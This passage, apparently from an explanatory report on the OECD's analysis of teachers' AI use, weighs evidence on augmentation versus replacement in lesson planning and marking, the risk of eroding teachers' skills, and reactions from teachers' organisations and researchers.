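If a teacher's own plan scores 6 out of 10, AI's scores 7 and their joint plan scores 6.5, AI has helped the teacher, but this is not augmentation because the joint plan is worse than AI's own. Cukurova cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments from many fields, in which people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone in 58% of cases. People and AI together tended to do better at creating content than at making complex decisions, and better when the person was more capable than AI at the task. On this evidence, lesson planning is a more promising task for augmentation than marking.

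The review also complicates the advice to keep AI's output subject to human judgement. If AI is more accurate than a teacher at a task, the teacher's corrections could make the result worse. The OECD's case for human judgement is therefore partly about responsibility, because someone has to answer to a student for an unfair mark and only a person can do that.

Human judgement also has to be more than a formality. Demszky said that teachers often accept AI's suggestions without editing them. *GenAITEd Ghana* (2026), a paper on an AI assistant for training teachers, cites a study in which teachers struggled to tell AI-written music lesson plans from human ones, although the human plans scored higher on quality. Requiring teachers to approve every plan would do little if they can't see its flaws.

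In its executive summary, the OECD calls augmentation the most effective approach. Cukurova is more cautious, writing that the AI tools available to teachers rarely challenge poor teaching decisions and that it is uncertain whether they can help teachers think more deeply about their work. The OECD's preferred approach is therefore partly a goal for developers, and most schools cannot yet choose it.

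TALIS can't show how teachers' use of AI divides between the three. The 64% of AI users who generated lesson plans or activities could have copied them, edited them or debated them with a chatbot. Cukurova told an OECD conference on the Outlook that most use was replacement, according to a blog post by Reda Sadki (2026), who works on training for health and humanitarian workers. Cukurova's chapter cites an analysis of more than four million chatbot conversations by the AI company Anthropic, which runs the chatbot. The analysis suggests that teachers tend to hand over routine tasks, but he points out that such records can't show whether a teacher later rewrote the result or threw it away.

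### Whether heavy use erodes teachers' skills

In his editorial, Cormann says many education experts worry that teachers who use AI extensively for marking, feedback or lesson planning could lose professional skills. A teacher who no longer reads essays closely, for example, may become slower to notice what students have misunderstood. The concern is plausible, but none of the studies Cukurova cites for it measured teachers' skills before and after a period of heavy AI use.

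The closest evidence comes from an American experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues, in which university students wrote a 20-minute essay alone, with a search engine or with ChatGPT. Within an hour, only 12% of the ChatGPT group could quote anything from their essay, compared with 89% in the other groups. Cukurova suggests that teachers who hand over whole tasks to AI may face a similar risk. But students can forget an essay without losing the ability to write one, and experienced teachers who stop planning lessons already have years of practice.

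Research from 2025 and 2026 offers indirect and mixed evidence. Selwyn and colleagues interviewed 57 teachers at eight schools in Sweden and Australia and found that generative AI often created hidden work, because teachers had to judge whether its output suited their students. This added to their workload, but they were still using their professional judgement. *Should There be a Teacher In-the-Loop?* (2026), a study of AI-personalised tasks in middle school, cites research in which teachers who planned lessons with AI also used it to improve their own understanding of concepts. In TALIS, the most common use of AI was to learn about or summarise a topic, so some of this use may have added to teachers' knowledge.

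How teachers use AI probably matters more than how often they use it. *GenAITEd Ghana* concludes from studies of MagicSchool, an AI tool for teachers, that gains in knowledge and skill depend on structured training, for instance with checklists for judging plans generated by AI. Demszky described trials in which teachers received automated reports on their lessons. After only two reports, they used the recommended techniques, such as building on students' ideas, up to 20% more than teachers who received none. The reports used older language software, not generative AI, to detect the techniques, but the trials still show that AI can strengthen a skill when it comments on a teacher's work instead of doing it.

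A proper test could copy the Turkish trial's design by letting a random half of teachers plan and mark with AI for a year, then asking all of them to do both without it. Cukurova presents two studies as examples of advanced teamwork between people and AI, but notes that neither measured whether the people involved became more or less competent. In Liu and Liang's study, AI sped up the grading of a coding assignment. In the other, by Reza and colleagues, ten mathematics experts wrote feedback for students with AI, which halved the workload they reported.

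In TALIS 2024, only about 9% of all teachers had used AI for marking even once in the previous year, so a widespread loss of marking skill by then is very unlikely. About 23% had used it for planning, so planning skill was more at risk. The risk may be greatest for new teachers who plan with AI from their first day, since they may not develop a skill that older colleagues already have.

### Reactions and later statements

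The main reaction from a teachers' organisation came at the OECD's conference. The OECD's *Event Agenda* lists David Edwards of Education International on a panel with Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education. According to Sadki, Edwards asked whether poor children would get chatbots while rich children got human tutors with AI to help them. The trials can't settle this concern about inequality because they measure whether a tool works, not who will receive it.

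Education International does not seem to have published a formal position on the Outlook. Its website has a separate article about TALIS, with a disclaimer that the opinions are the author's and may not reflect the organisation's policies. The author is fairly optimistic and sees a chance for AI to take over administrative work, which 52% of teachers call a significant source of stress, compared with 45% for classroom discipline and 31% for having too many lessons to teach. That hope is compatible with Edwards's worry about who will be left with only a chatbot.

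Demszky raised a similar objection in her interview for the Outlook. When the OECD asked whether AI tools could help in places with too few teachers, she warned against assuming that human teachers are unavailable, because replacing them with technology could make access to them more unequal. The interviewers replied that they meant helping inexperienced people teach better, not replacing teachers. The Tutor CoPilot trial supports that narrower aim, since every pupil in it had a human tutor.

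Sadki largely agrees with the OECD but is blunter about jobs. He argues that leaders can no longer credibly tell professionals that AI won't take over their work, and says his own organisation already uses it to replace some staff functions. He also reports Schleicher's warning that AI could either help teachers design lessons or reduce them to carrying out scripted ones.

The OECD's later advice goes further on marking. Vincent-Lancrin writes in a list of 19 points at the end of his May 2026 slides that teachers "should not outsource assessment to AI". Earlier in the slides, he presents Liu and Liang's faster grading as a productivity gain. The two are compatible if a teacher checks the marks, but checking uses some of the time saved. He also writes that AI "should empower teachers, not watch them", but none of the ten statements in TALIS covers surveillance of teachers.
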